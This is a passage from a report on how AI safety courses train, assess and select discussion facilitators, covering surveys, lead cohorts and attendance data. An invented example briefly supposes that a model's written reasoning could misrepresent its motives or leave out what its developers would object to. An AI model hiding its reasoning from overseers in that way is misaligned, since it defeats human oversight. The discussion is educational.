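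The written exercises were short and practical. In one, trainees skimmed eight pages of guidelines in a chapter of *The Facilitation of Groups*, by Hunter, Bailey and Taylor. They picked two guidelines that appealed to them and described how they could follow each at a future event. An AI safety facilitator who picked a guideline about listening might write, "In week 3, I will let two people respond before I say anything," which is easier to act on than a resolution to listen better.

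In the workshops, trainees practised by leading discussions about facilitation, using an online whiteboard. One discussion was about common ways to fail as a facilitator and how avoiding one can lead to another. For example, a facilitator afraid of silence may talk too much, and one afraid of lecturing may leave a confused group without help. One trainee led the conversation for about 15 minutes, and then everyone, including the trainee, spent a few minutes writing feedback.

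In a longer activity, which took 40 minutes, one trainee led the group for 15 minutes in criticising an existing learning activity, using evidence about how people learn. Another trainee then led the group in redesigning that learning activity. At the end, everyone gave feedback to both trainees.

Nobody had to act in these exercises, because the group was discussing a question its members wanted answered. Trainees also facilitated for much longer than in McCurdy's mock discussions, so they had time to notice a conversation going badly and try to change it. But a trainee might go the full 15 minutes without anyone interrupting or refusing to speak, whereas McCurdy's role cards guaranteed a difficult participant. With turns this long, a group of nine would need two and a quarter hours to give everyone a turn, not counting feedback.

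### The APPLES cycle

In the second week, trainees learned APPLES, a model of facilitation based on asking questions. The facilitator asks a question, pauses to give people time to think, picks someone to answer, listens, elaborates on what that person said, and summarises the contributions before asking the next question. Saeri and Noetel adapted the cycle from *Mastering Facilitation* (2020) and made it less strict.

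In this invented example, a cohort is discussing whether people can keep an AI system safe by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Nadia, the facilitator, wants the group to decide how far to rely on this method.

Nadia asks when a model's written reasoning might give a false picture of why it did something. When nobody speaks, she waits ten seconds and then picks Grace, who wrote in the shared document that the reading was too optimistic but has not spoken yet. Grace says that people often make a decision first and find reasons for it afterwards, and a model might do the same. Nadia lets her finish, then adds that the reasoning could then look sensible without affecting the answer, and asks how anyone could check.

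Omar suggests changing the reasoning halfway through to see whether the answer changes too. Felix says a model could pass that test and still leave out anything its developers would object to. Nadia summarises that Omar's test would catch reasoning that has no effect on the answer, but could miss reasoning that leaves something out. She asks Felix whether she has understood him, and he says yes. She then asks what the group would let such a model do without supervision, and the cycle starts again.

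Facilitators who use the adapted version keep asking themselves, "What is our purpose right now?" Nadia wanted a decision, so she picked someone with doubts and summarised the group's remaining concerns. If she had wanted to check that everyone understood the reading, she could have asked for an explanation of the method, picked someone who seemed unsure, and elaborated with an example. She may not need to pick anyone when people are already responding to each other, and she didn't pick Omar or Felix.

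Elaborating is probably the hardest step for someone who knows the subject well. Nadia could easily have spent three minutes describing research on whether models' written reasoning is accurate. Instead, she added one sentence and a question, so the group did the next piece of thinking. When summarising, a facilitator can unintentionally leave out an objection they dislike. Asking Felix whether the summary was right took a few seconds and gave him a chance to correct it.

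Most of the steps resemble advice facilitators get elsewhere, such as being comfortable with silence. The cycle puts them in an order that a nervous facilitator can remember. Nadia's exchange would take about three minutes, so a trainee could complete the cycle several times in a 15-minute turn but perhaps only once in one of McCurdy's mock discussions.

### What trainees reported

Nine trainees answered a survey before the course and seven answered one afterwards. They rated their confidence in asking questions, active listening, planning and preparation, reading the room, and managing participants. Average confidence rose by about half a point on a five-point scale, with gains in all five areas. The gain was largest in managing participants and smallest in asking questions.

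The other ratings were high. The median trainee called the course "very helpful" and thought there was an 80–95% chance that it had improved their facilitation. Five of the seven gave 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. Five could remember which need they had described before the course, and four of those said the course had met it. If the final survey had shown each person's earlier answer, nobody would have had to remember it.

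Like McCurdy's trainees, they valued practice followed by feedback. One called the course "a lot of learning by doing". Two people who had attended also praised it in comments on the published evaluation, and one said that staff of small non-profits find it hard to get training like this.

With only seven answers, the details of the confidence ratings may mean very little. One person moving up a single point raises the average by 0.14, so one or two people could account for the difference between the areas with the largest and smallest gains. The activities that Saeri and Noetel added on group dynamics may explain the large gain in managing participants, but the sample is too small to tell.

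The two averages also came from different groups of people, since Saeri and Noetel compared the nine who answered the first survey with the seven who answered the second. If the seven were all among the nine, and the other two had started out one point less confident than the rest, losing those two would have raised the average by about 0.2 even if nobody had changed. They would have had to start more than two points lower to account for the whole half-point, which is possible but unlikely. Comparing each person's two answers would have avoided the problem.

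There was no comparison group either. The trainees were organisers who wanted to improve and ran events as part of their work or volunteering, so some might have become more confident over the same few weeks without a course. They also submitted their ratings to their trainers, which may have made the ratings more generous.

Confidence is an uncertain measure of skill, even with a large sample. One trainee wrote that the course took a topic they "thought was easy" and showed them how much they had to learn. Someone like that might rate themselves lower after becoming a better facilitator. This could explain why confidence in asking questions rose least, even though the course gave that skill a lot of attention. Trainees may also have rated themselves highly on it at the start, leaving less room for their ratings to rise.

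### Three months later

Saeri and Noetel surveyed the trainees again three months after the course, which is unusual for facilitator training in this field. They asked trainees to describe the most significant changes in their skills and confidence, in participation at their events, and in the wider effective altruism community.

Trainees said they were listening more actively, summarising more, and checking whether they had understood people. These habits are specific and match steps in the APPLES cycle, so the answers are more convincing than a general statement that the course had helped. Some had also become more willing to rely on the group's knowledge instead of leading everything themselves. One felt more confident when filming interviews with members of the public.

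They also reported that people took part more in their fellowships, book clubs and other events. Some had tried looser formats that gave participants more say. A BlueDot facilitator with a timed plan would have less freedom to do this but could still use the same listening habits within each activity.

Most trainees saw little or no change in the wider community, though one said that the course had helped them mentor other organisers. The lack of wider change is not surprising after three months, since about ten people running somewhat better meetings would be unlikely to have a visible effect across two countries.

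The follow-up is better evidence than the end-of-course survey because trainees had used the skills at real events by then, but they were still judging themselves. Asking about the most significant changes also encourages people to find some, and those who had changed nothing had less reason to reply. Saeri and Noetel do not say how many people answered. Reports from participants in those fellowships and book clubs, or attendance figures from before and after the course, would have shown whether other people noticed a difference.

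### Why the course may be hard to scale

Saeri and Noetel think versions of the course could be very useful, but they doubt it would be easy to offer to many more people. Some trainees told them the most valuable part was the atmosphere the two had created, in which trainees felt safe to try something, fail, hear criticism and try again.

Saeri and Noetel suspect that this matters more for facilitation than for a technical skill such as cost-benefit analysis. People may assume that running a discussion is easy or obvious, so doing it badly in front of colleagues can feel more embarrassing than getting a calculation wrong. If so, an organiser who copied the exercises would also have to choose the setting, the trainees and especially the trainers carefully. They call this an intuition and did not test it by having someone else teach the course.

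Two trainers would have enough time to run a larger version of the course. EA Virtual Programs had about 100 facilitators in 2021. Training them in groups of 11 would take nine or ten groups, or about 40 hours of workshops for each trainer, which two people could do in a few weeks. It would be harder to find trainers whom strangers trust enough to fail in front of. A large programme would soon need more than two trainers, and the new ones would need training too.

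The need for trained moderators can grow quickly. In summer 2024, AIS Collab Germany had 60 active participants in nine groups, with nine moderators. By spring 2025, it had assigned 236 participants to groups. At the same group size, it would have needed about 35 moderators, so a training method that worked for nine people in one workshop would have had to work for nearly four times as many within a year.

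Organisers can copy at least one of Saeri and Noetel's methods for creating the right atmosphere. During the workshops, they asked trainees what was working and what to change, then adjusted later activities. This improved the course and let trainees watch an experienced facilitator accept criticism. A student organiser could take the first practice turn, ask what went badly, and repeat part of it using the group's advice. The others would have less reason to worry about making mistakes in their own turns.

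### BlueDot's Facilitator Training

After 2023, BlueDot kept the two-week format but added a little more training time. AI Safety Fundamentals told prospective facilitators to expect two hours of independent study and a two-hour group discussion hosted by BlueDot in each of the two weeks before their course. The training taught facilitation skills rather than AI safety, which applicants already had to know.

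BlueDot Impact's written course, which is available online, has three units. *Unit 1*, on effective learning, has 45 minutes of required resources, including a facilitator's handbook and a text on the science of learning. Optional texts cover the evidence for think-pair-share and the flipped classroom, in which people study the material beforehand and work with it in the meeting. BlueDot's own courses use both methods. Facilitators who know why participants write before they talk may be less likely to skip the writing when time is short.

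BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, on running sessions, also has 45 minutes of resources. Trainees return to the handbook and read about facilitating learning, questioning techniques for teachers, and answers to facilitators' common questions. The optional resources include an archive of questions, a guide to challenging behaviour, and a comparison of instructors with facilitators.

The last unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, is about coaching participants and has only 15 minutes of required resources. It includes a summary of *The Coaching Habit*, a book that encourages managers to ask more questions and give less advice. An optional resource explains GROW, a framework for coaching conversations in which someone describes their goal, their present reality, their options and what they will do. The unit prepares facilitators to coach, a part of the job that the other units mostly leave out. For example,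 a participant who wants to work in AI policy may need help deciding what to do next month more than they need another explanation of the readings.

Trainees can get a certificate after the final exercises. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* ends by encouraging them to share their reflections with people they know.

The required resources in the three units add up to an hour and three quarters. AI Safety Fundamentals set aside four hours for independent study, so trainees presumably spent much of that time on exercises and optional reading. The training lasted two weeks, but facilitators were paid for three training units, so the short coaching unit probably shared a week with another unit.

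People outside BlueDot now take the course as self-study unless they organise the meetings themselves. One BlueDot Impact page offered only the resources and exercises, but BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses 2026* adds the session plans, so a local group can also hold the meetings.

BlueDot Impact may still train its own facilitators live, but it does not advertise this. Its course summary covers its four main courses, a project course and a two-hour introduction, and omits Facilitator Training.

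Self-study can reach a thousand people as easily as ten, but someone studying alone cannot practise interrupting a person or waiting through a silence, and has nobody to tell them what they missed. A group that uses the course should follow the advice in the title of one of the coaching unit's required texts, "Do the Real Thing", and spend its time together on practice. For example, four new facilitators could each do the first unit at home and meet for two hours to lead short discussions, then do the same with the second unit a week later. They could leave the coaching unit until their participants start asking about next steps.

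### Training before the course or support during it

Other programmes spend less time on training before the course, and some offer more help once it has begun. The table compares several of them, based on their own descriptions.

| Programme | Live training beforehand | Individual preparation | Support during the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Virtual Programs, 2021 | One mandatory session, plus optional ones | Written advice | Not described |
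| BlueDot, early 2023 | Two 90-minute sessions | One to two hours of reading or exercises | Not described |
| BlueDot, later recruitment page | Two two-hour sessions | Two hours a week | Optional check-ins and Slack |
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society, November 2025 | One hour | Not described | Weekly check-ins, Slack and calls on request |
| AI Safety Collab, winter 2026 | Offered, length not described | Not described | Slack |

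The Center for AI Safety's course, AI Safety, Ethics and Society, gives facilitators examples of how to run each session and offers them weekly check-ins throughout. Over a facilitator's 12 weeks of work, even 20-minute check-ins would add up to four hours, as much live contact as BlueDot's two training sessions. Facilitators can use them to ask about something that happened in a recent session, which is difficult to do in training before the course. But attendance and scheduling may take up the check-ins, and help with a bad session comes only after the cohort has sat through it. The Center prefers facilitators who have taught or facilitated before but does not require it, so many of them may need less practice beforehand.

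AIS Collab Germany similarly recommended, after its first two rounds, that moderators meet halfway through the course to share what they had learned. This takes very little work to organise, and moderators who have each run four meetings have plenty to compare.

AI Safety Collab trains facilitators for local groups and handles the groups' applications and scheduling, according to ENAIS and colleagues. Central training makes sense for such a network because a local group with one facilitator has nobody to practise with. In summer 2025, ENAIS also pooled facilitators across groups, so a person trained in one city could lead participants from another.

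The word "trained" can cover very different amounts of preparation. The Better Futures Fellowship, a newer course on improving the long-term future, advertises a record of 173 trained facilitators and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of AI safety courses. That is about one facilitator for every six participants, which suggests that nearly everyone who led a group counted as trained. Some may have had several hours of practice and others a short call about the software.

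Short courses also make long training harder to justify. AI Safety Collab's winter course had only four weeks of discussion, so two weeks of training would have been half as long as the course. BlueDot now runs most of its courses in a five-day version as well as a five-week one. Eight hours of training is easier to justify for someone who will lead a new cohort every month than for someone who will lead only five meetings. A programme that wants to train its facilitators thoroughly therefore has a good reason to keep the same people for several rounds.

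## How facilitators are assessed and materials revised

A programme that keeps the same facilitators for several rounds can help them improve, but only if it finds out how their meetings go. Organisers seldom sit in on a cohort. They rely on comments, forms, attendance records and the occasional recording, and use the same information to correct the session guides. Every method leaves somebody out:

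| Method | What it can detect | Who or what it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the session document | Confusing instructions, badly timed activities | Absent people, and anyone unwilling to criticise under their own name |
| Anonymous link | Complaints about the facilitator or the group | Absent people, and anyone who doesn't bother to open it |
| Post-session form | Struggling participants, problems with the plan | Participants' own views, and facilitators in a hurry |
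| Participants' ratings | A reading or meeting that was much worse than the rest | People who have stopped coming |
| End-of-course survey | What people valued or disliked, looking back | Most people who dropped out |
| Recordings | Who spoke, for how long, and where the group got lost | What people thought but did not say |
| Interviews | Reasons, and how much people remember | People who do not reply to the invitation |

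### Feedback after each meeting

At the end of most discussion meetings in BlueDot Impact's March 2024 alignment course, each participant filled in a row of a shared table with their takeaways and their feedback for the organisers and facilitator. BlueDot asked them what they had enjoyed, what had gone badly and what could be better.

Asking for written comments during the session probably gets an answer from nearly everyone present, while they still remember which instruction confused them. But the facilitator and the whole cohort can read each comment next to its writer's name, so participants will probably report that an activity was too short but may not say that the facilitator talks too much.

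The last discussion meeting had no feedback table. Instead, participants spent seven minutes thanking each other in writing, with a separate row for the facilitator. Organisers should not treat these comments as an assessment, because participants were instructed only to express thanks.

Chris's participants at BlueDot Impact also get a link to an anonymous form every week. He asks people to tag him in a comment about anything urgent so he can fix it. He does not report how many people use either. In a group of six, he may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous complaint, and he can't ask the writer what they meant. If the answers go only to the facilitator, the organisers learn nothing from them.

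### Why facilitators neglect forms

Facilitators notice things that participants do not report. *How to run Remote IDF*, a guide for facilitators of an online effective altruism fellowship during a pandemic lockdown, asks them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a form after every meeting. They record lessons for others running the same session, make notes on their participants, and consider how they could moderate better. An organiser also checks in with each facilitator for up to 15 minutes a week, so problems missing from the forms can still come up.

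The post-session form alone would take a facilitator up to two hours over eight meetings, and a volunteer can easily skip it. On BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, facilitators ignored it most of the time. The organisers had no other record of attendance, so they did not know who was coming to each meeting. They also did not know whether people were doing the readings. A missing form could mean that the meeting had gone well or that nobody had turned up. After the 2021 round, the organisers had planned automatic emails to chase missing forms, but either they never set these up or the emails did not solve the problem.

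By 2024, BlueDot's software recorded attendance when participants joined the call, which is much more reliable because nobody has to remember to report it. Participants also ticked off and rated each reading on the course website. But an attendance record can't show that two of the six people present never spoke, so the organisers still need to hear from the facilitator. Without attendance to cover, the facilitator's form could be as short as two questions: who seems to be struggling, and what should the next person to run this session do differently?

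### Ratings and final surveys

After the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals, participants on average rated their facilitators 8.4 out of 10, the discussions 7.8, the readings 7.5 and the exercises 5.7. Of the 168 people accepted, 83 responded, so at least about 30% of the roughly 120 who attended regularly did not.

These ratings are more useful for judging the programme than for judging one facilitator. The round had 33 cohorts, and each gave only two or three answers on average. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a facilitator's average could easily be a point too high or too low by chance. An average of 4 gives an organiser good reason to talk to the group, but the organiser should not conclude that a facilitator with a 9 is better than one with an 8.

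A low rating may also be caused by something other than what people rated. The exercises were rated poorly partly because facilitators did not ask about them, so participants saw little reason to do them. An organiser who looked only at the scores might have rewritten the exercises and left the facilitator's guide unchanged. BlueDot later built its exercises into the meetings, and some became participants' favourite activities.

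Moderator ratings can be high even when many participants stop attending. At AIS Collab Germany in winter 2023, weekly attendance fell from about 90% to about 40% by week 8, yet the 18 or so people who answered the survey gave their moderators about 4.3 out of 5. Anyone who left because of a poor moderator probably did not answer the survey.

Organisers can get more answers by setting aside ten minutes of the last meeting for the final survey. This takes some discussion time, and people may answer more kindly with the facilitator on the call, so the facilitator should explain who will read the answers. It also misses people who have already left. For its March 2024 survey, BlueDot wrote to everyone it had accepted, including people who dropped out early, and sent a reminder. The 2021 organisers emailed participants a drop-out form after the first week, but later thought they should have done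 more when someone missed several sessions. Organisers could message people after a second absence, while they still remember why they stayed away.

### What facilitators changed in 2021

The 2021 organisers also surveyed the facilitators, and 15 of the 28 replied. They were asked where they had departed from the written guide with good results. Some had:

- given participants about ten minutes at the start to read the prompts, add their own and vote for the ones they wanted to discuss
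- kept a shared document for planning the discussion and collecting questions and comments
- asked each participant to choose a week, summarise its readings and chair that discussion

All three give participants more say over the meeting, and the last gives them part of the facilitator's job. The answers are a good source of ideas, but the question asked only about successes, so a facilitator whose participants had refused to chair, or had chaired badly, had no obvious place to mention it.

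Their advice to future facilitators was to socialise at the start, ask participants what they wanted from the session, know the main AI safety articles well and bring the group back from tangents. One described the job as guiding participants while they form and explore their own thoughts. Facilitators spent an average of 2.6 hours a week on the programme outside meetings, though this varied a lot.

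The organisers planned to put several of these ideas into the next guide. It would include a shared document where participants could list what confused them before the meeting, and perhaps a short summary of each reading by a participant. They also wanted facilitators to meet each participant individually by the end of the first week. Some participants had said they were tired after an hour, while others wanted to talk for much longer, so the organisers decided to recommend a break and to let facilitators end a 90-minute meeting after 60 minutes.

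By March 2024, BlueDot's meetings began with participants writing questions in a shared document. The 2021 survey may have contributed to this, but *How to run Remote IDF* had already suggested that a group list topics in a shared document before each meeting.

### Lead cohorts

BlueDot used lead cohorts to find problems early enough to fix them for most participants on the same course, whereas a survey at the end can only help the next round. Jones (2024), in *What is a lead cohort?*, describes these cohorts as beta testers for the readings, exercises and activities, and says they usually run about a week ahead. For the March 2024 course, the first lead cohort met on 27 February, five days before the official start.

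BlueDot usually records a lead cohort's meetings. Staff look for activities that confuse people, bore them or fail to teach what they should. They also read the comments in the session document, and correct the template before other facilitators copy it. Participants learn about the recording in advance and can object or move to another cohort. Only core staff can watch the recordings, which they delete after the course.

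In one March activity, participants used a website to browse a language model's features, and some found the site confusing. According to Jones, most of the confusion disappeared after he added instructions and reordered the activities. This is fairly convincing evidence that the changes worked, because the earlier and later groups took the same course and did the same activity a short time apart.

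Staff reviewing recordings noticed that poor sound was making discussions worse, as earlier participants had complained. BlueDot published advice on sound quality and offered to pay for better microphones. Seven people claimed a total of £261. Jones heard no complaints about sound that round and thought the meetings sounded better, but said the scheme was hard to evaluate.

A lead cohort also has to put up with mistakes that later groups avoid, and it may not resemble those groups. BlueDot tried to group people with similar experience. In March, participants in less technical cohorts were especially likely to find the readings on the inner workings of models difficult. A lead cohort of software engineers might not have noticed the problem.

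A student society can do something similar without BlueDot's staff or software. If it has two cohorts, one can meet on Monday and the other on Thursday. The Monday facilitator can then correct the plan before Thursday's session, or just tell the other facilitator which activities took much longer than expected.

### The March 2024 review

BlueDot Impact wrote its review of the March course mainly for its own staff, but also for applicants, local organisers and possible funders. BlueDot therefore had some reason to present the course well, although the review describes plenty of mistakes. The results are more than two years old, and BlueDot has since changed its courses a lot.

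The final survey asked open questions about what had been most valuable and what had not been great. Jones grouped the answers by theme:

| What people valued | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Readings and exercises | 63% |
| Group discussions | 50% |
| Contact with other participants | 24% |
| Knowledgeable and friendly facilitators | 20% |
| Completing a project | 15% |
| Feeling part of a community | 9% |
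| Career guidance | 7% |

The 20% who praised facilitators did so unprompted, so the other 80% were not necessarily unhappy. Many people who praised the discussions may have had a good facilitator without thinking to mention it. One participant praised a facilitator for making the group think through its own questions before he answered them.

Jones lists complaints that appeared in as few as 1% of responses, and none is specifically about poor facilitators. The most common, in 16% of responses, was about the course website, which was slow and lost people's written exercises. BlueDot could probably have done more for participants in that round by fixing the website than by improving its session plans. But people tend to remember losing their work more easily than a discussion that could have been better, and anyone who left because of their facilitator may not have answered the survey.

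Besides teach-swap-explain and the role-play, participants enjoyed trying to break real AI models and browsing a model's features. All four activities gave them something to do besides share an opinion. The written comments were useful because people often wrote what an activity had taught them, as well as whether they had enjoyed it.

According to Jones, large cohorts on BlueDot's pandemics course also preferred more time in pairs. BlueDot wrote this into the plan for a March session on policy proposals, which advised cohorts of six or more to consider another ten minutes in pairs and a shorter group discussion. In its revised facilitator training, BlueDot told facilitators they could adjust any session this way.

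The same rule may not suit every subject. Participants on BlueDot Impact's governance course had asked for fewer breakout rooms, but alignment participants interviewed a few months later did not, even though both courses used breakouts about equally often. BlueDot concluded that the difference probably came from the content or the audience.

Facilitators' feedback led to a larger change in how BlueDot grouped participants. After the seven discussion sessions, BlueDot moved participants into new cohorts for four weeks of project work. Attendance fell from 74% at the last discussion meeting to 54% at the first project meeting. Participants disliked having a new group and a new meeting time. Several facilitators called the reshuffle a mistake, and one reported that the new groups were much less engaged than the old ones, which had formed a bond. Attendance might have fallen somewhat anyway when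 people had to start their own projects. But the drop was consistent with the complaints from participants and facilitators, and BlueDot kept cohorts together in later rounds.

### The June 2024 review and interviews

In the June round, 50% of participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March. Judges rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, up from 42%. Keeping cohorts together may have helped, but BlueDot Impact had also introduced templates for proposals and write-ups, regular goal-setting, clearer requirements for peer feedback and examples of good projects. It could not tell which change had caused the improvement. It had also started recruiting judges through a formal process, so the standard for "high-quality" may have changed.

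Cohorts shrank as attendance declined, and BlueDot disbanded some of them, which frustrated participants and facilitators. In one case, it gave a cohort and its facilitator little warning and no chance to continue, and later said this was probably a mistake. Organisers who look only at attendance may see a problem when four people remain in a group meant for eight, but those four may be happy and not want to join strangers. Organisers can check with a single message before disbanding the group.

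The interviews gave more detail about facilitators than the survey had. Participants liked facilitators who summarised their points clearly, asked questions of people who had not spoken for a while, commented on their writing and answered questions between meetings. A good icebreaker made some people more willing to risk a wrong answer. Participants also appreciated being pushed to think critically, for example when a facilitator asked whether a company's claim was true.

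They also showed that paired discussions were less useful for very technical ideas, because sometimes neither partner knew the right answer. A simple rating could have hidden this problem. A facilitator can respond by visiting the rooms sooner or going over the answer afterwards.

Feedback can also conflict. Some people thought the course focused too much on near-term risks from AI, and an equal number thought it focused too much on long-term ones. Averaging these answers on a scale from "too near-term" to "too long-term" would hide the disagreement, because they would cancel out.

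BlueDot also used the interviews to check what people had learned, asking them to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots, about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most interviewees remembered that human raters judge a model's answers and that training then makes the model produce more of the kind the raters prefer. They also knew that this can reward answers that merely look right. Few could explain the intermediate steps, in which a second model learns to predict the raters' judgements and its scores guide the training of the first.

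This is better evidence of learning than a satisfaction rating, because people can enjoy a discussion and remember nothing from it. But it can't show how much the facilitators contributed, because some people said they were thinking back to a diagram in the reading, and BlueDot interviewed only people who had completed the discussion phase.

### Figures since 2024

Later evidence is more limited. BlueDot Impact ran a short bootcamp in May 2025 for people considering operations jobs at AI safety organisations. By 2 June, 86% of the ratings on its website were five stars. Some participants had trouble submitting feedback there, so the figure may leave out people who were annoyed with the site. The ratings were also for the course rather than its facilitators.

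The written comments were more useful for revising the plan. Many participants said that discussions of crisis scenarios were cut short, and suggested adding half an hour or covering one scenario instead of two. Many also thought that 20 minutes was too long to discuss a practical exercise, partly because not everyone had finished it. These discussions were in different meetings, so BlueDot could not have moved time from one to the other, but covering only one scenario would have left more time for it without lengthening the meeting. One suggestion was to share the questions beforehand so that people would not have to rush their writing.

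BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists the organisation's posts from the first part of the year, and none of the titles suggests a course review. AIS Collab Germany reported how many people it placed in groups in spring 2025, but left blanks for attendance, completion and the number of moderators. The two reviews from 2024 therefore remain the most detailed published accounts of how a large AI safety course revised its session plans.

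### Why attendance can't show what worked

Even the basic attendance figures are hard to compare. Jones reported in July 2024 that 74% of March participants attended session 7, the last discussion session. The June review gives 67% for session 8, which had become the last discussion session after BlueDot added one, and compares it with 71% in March. That 71% doesn't match March's session 8, which was the first project meeting and had 54% attendance, or its session 6, which Jones put at 75%. BlueDot may have recalculated the figure for session 7 using a different list of participants, but it does not explain the change. Attendance at the last discussion session fell by four or seven percentage points between the two rounds, depending on which March figure is right.

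BlueDot Impact thought the extra session had probably caused the fall. But Jones, who compared March with earlier courses that had one more session, argued that the difference in length mattered little because attendance had dropped by only one point between sessions 6 and 7. Both could be right if the new session drove people away, but participants rated all its readings above 4 out of 5. June's attendance at session 7 would make a fairer comparison, but BlueDot does not report it.

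The rise in attendance between March 2023 and March 2024 is even harder to explain, because BlueDot had changed its application process as well as its materials and software. During the 2024 course, its software removed people who missed two sessions in a row, and a bug removed some who should have stayed. If BlueDot excluded removed people from its calculations, its attendance rate could have risen without anyone attending more often.

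It is also hard to link results to a particular facilitator. Jones counted 1,052 requests to switch cohorts, so one participant might have met several facilitators. BlueDot Impact still sometimes disbands or reshuffles groups because of attendance, according to its *Facilitate our courses*. People from a failing cohort may then end up in a successful one, and a new facilitator may get the credit or blame for a group that someone else shaped.

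Good support can lower recorded attendance. In the March project phase, several participants met their facilitator individually instead of attending the group session because they found this more useful, and they were recorded as absent.

Careers are closer to what BlueDot cares about, but are even harder to connect to a session guide. Of the 342 people offered places on the 2022 alignment course, 18 already worked on AI safety. By 2024, BlueDot counted 123 who did so roughly full-time. Many participants had already wanted to work in the field, however, and BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the 123 would not have been working in it without the course. The course had only a few open-ended prompts for each discussion, so a course with a very basic guide can have impressive graduates, but this does not show that detailed plans are unnecessary.

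A fair test would randomly assign cohorts to the old or new guide during the same round, with the same readings, software and selection process. Random assignment would make it unlikely that all the best facilitators ended up with the new guide. Facilitators using different guides would also have to avoid sharing documents, which is difficult when they talk every week.

The test would need to be large. If 74% of participants normally attend the last discussion, an organiser would need about 250 people using each guide for a good chance of detecting a rise to 84%. Detecting a rise to 79% would take about 1,100 people, or around 140 cohorts of eight, for each guide. People in the same cohort may leave together, as they did in a few cohorts in 2021, which would increase the number of people needed.

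A small group can't run such a test on attendance, but it can measure an outcome closer to what the guide is meant to change. If the new plan is meant to get quiet people talking, an observer can count how many participants speak in the whole-group discussion. If it is meant to help people understand an idea, the facilitator can ask everyone a week later to write a two-sentence explanation without notes.

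## Subject knowledge, selection and pay

A facilitator with a good guide knows what to ask, but may not know whether an unexpected answer is right. Some organisers think a reliable beginner can manage with a guide and some training. Others look for people who already know much more than the readings cover, and pay to get them.

### Two views of who should facilitate

A new facilitator may lack experience of running discussions, knowledge of the subject, or both. The Centre for Effective Altruism doesn't insist on either, as long as the person is reliable and thoughtful. A few hours of training can help with the lack of experience, but that isn't enough time to learn a technical field.

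Student groups disagree about how much facilitators need to know. An organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, who ran an eight-week AI safety course for about nine people, did not feel ready to start but was glad to have done it. The organiser thinks facilitators do not have to know everything, because they learn by teaching and can draw on what the group knows. Northwestern's group asked for slightly more in *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship*, which invited anyone comfortable with the syllabus to facilitate. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Georgia Tech's organisers recommend choosing facilitators for deep and broad knowledge of AI safety and for people skills, the traits their fellows called most useful.

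BlueDot has raised its requirements for facilitators over time. AI Safety Fundamentals required them to know the curriculum and to have worked in a relevant area, such as machine learning research or public policy. Knowledge beyond the curriculum helped but wasn't required. BlueDot Impact now requires it, and counts a lack of direct experience in AI safety or governance against an applicant. It wants facilitators who can challenge participants likely to become leaders in the field, and who can spot talented people and help them find opportunities. Spotting and helping talented people also takes contacts, which facilitators can't get from a session guide.

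Not all the facilitators in the summer 2021 round would have met this standard. The organisers judged that 11 of the 28 knew about as much machine learning as a computer science undergraduate, and only four had a doctorate or professional experience in it. Those who answered the final survey had previously read about two thirds of the core texts on average. Participants still rated their facilitators highly. The organisers had matched facilitators with participants of similar background, so an undergraduate would seldom have had to lead a group of researchers. The ratings are some evidence for the relaxed view, but participants couldn't mark facilitators down for errors they didn't notice.

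High standards for facilitators also limit how many people a fellowship can accept, which ratings don't measure. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech's group received 244 applications for its technical and policy fellowships and accepted about 80 people. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* says that the group lost several great applicants because it lacked capacity, and recommends running more fellowships. Organisers' time may have limited the group as much as the supply of facilitators. But for the people it turned away, the choice may have been between a less expert facilitator and no group at all.

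### When a participant is confidently wrong

Suppose a cohort is discussing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training chatbots in which a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict people's judgements. Ben, a software engineer, says the reward model checks each answer before the user sees it, so a company only has to make the check stricter. Two others agree and start discussing how strict it should be.

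Ben has misunderstood the standard method. The reward model scores answers during training, and the chatbot normally works without it afterwards. Some companies run separate filters on a chatbot's answers, which may be what he has in mind. The facilitator's guide covers biased raters but not this mistake.

Priya, the facilitator, runs discussions well but knows only what she has read for the course. She can notice that the conversation now depends on Ben's claim and ask where he found it, or ask someone else to describe each step from a rater's judgement to the answer on a user's screen. Explaining the steps may expose the mistake. If it doesn't, she can write the claim down as an open question, look it up during the break or ask another facilitator, and report back. A current language model would very probably answer such a standard question correctly.

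But Priya will do this only if she suspects a problem or routinely checks important claims. She has little reason to suspect a problem, because Ben sounds sure, he works with software and nobody has objected. Checking every important claim would catch more errors, but she would spend just as long on the true ones.

A facilitator who knows the method notices Ben's mistake immediately. They can also tell that it matters because the group's proposal depends on it, whereas a mistake about the number of raters could wait. They can distinguish his factual error from researchers' ongoing debate about how well human judgements can guide a system that knows more than the judges. If nobody else corrects him, they can do it in a sentence.

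Experts may also talk for ten minutes when a sentence would do. An expert would do well to ask for the steps first, like Priya, so that the group has a chance to find the error, and to correct it only if they miss it.

### Evidence from medical schools

Medical schools have studied a similar choice for decades. In problem-based learning, small groups of students work through a realistic case while a tutor guides them instead of lecturing. The University of Calgary uses similar case-based groups, and it ran short of specialists to lead them when its classes more than doubled in four years. It began paying general doctors known for good teaching to lead the groups, and these doctors also took an 80-hour course in how to teach.

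*A prospective randomized trial of content expertise versus process expertise* (Peets, Cooke and colleagues, 2010) compared these doctors with specialists. It randomly assigned 151 first-year students to 11 groups for a 12-week course on the heart and lungs. Specialists in those fields led five groups, the trained teachers led three, and the other three had some sessions with each. All the tutors had the same cases, questions and suggested answers.

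Students averaged 76.1% in the final exam when taught by specialists, 78.2% with a mixture and 79.5% with the trained teachers. These differences could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.11). In a separate analysis that allowed for students' earlier marks, Peets and colleagues estimated that a trained teacher added 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 5.4. The benefit could therefore be close to zero, but there is no sign in the trial that students did worse with a generalist.

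This is good evidence about skilled teachers but weak evidence about beginners. The trained teachers were practising doctors who already knew something about hearts and lungs, and they had ten times BlueDot's eight hours of training. The closest equivalent in an AI safety course would be an experienced teacher with a background in machine learning taking over from an alignment researcher. The Calgary students could also catch their group's mistakes in lectures or while revising for the exam. Participants in a voluntary course have no exam, and some only skim the readings.

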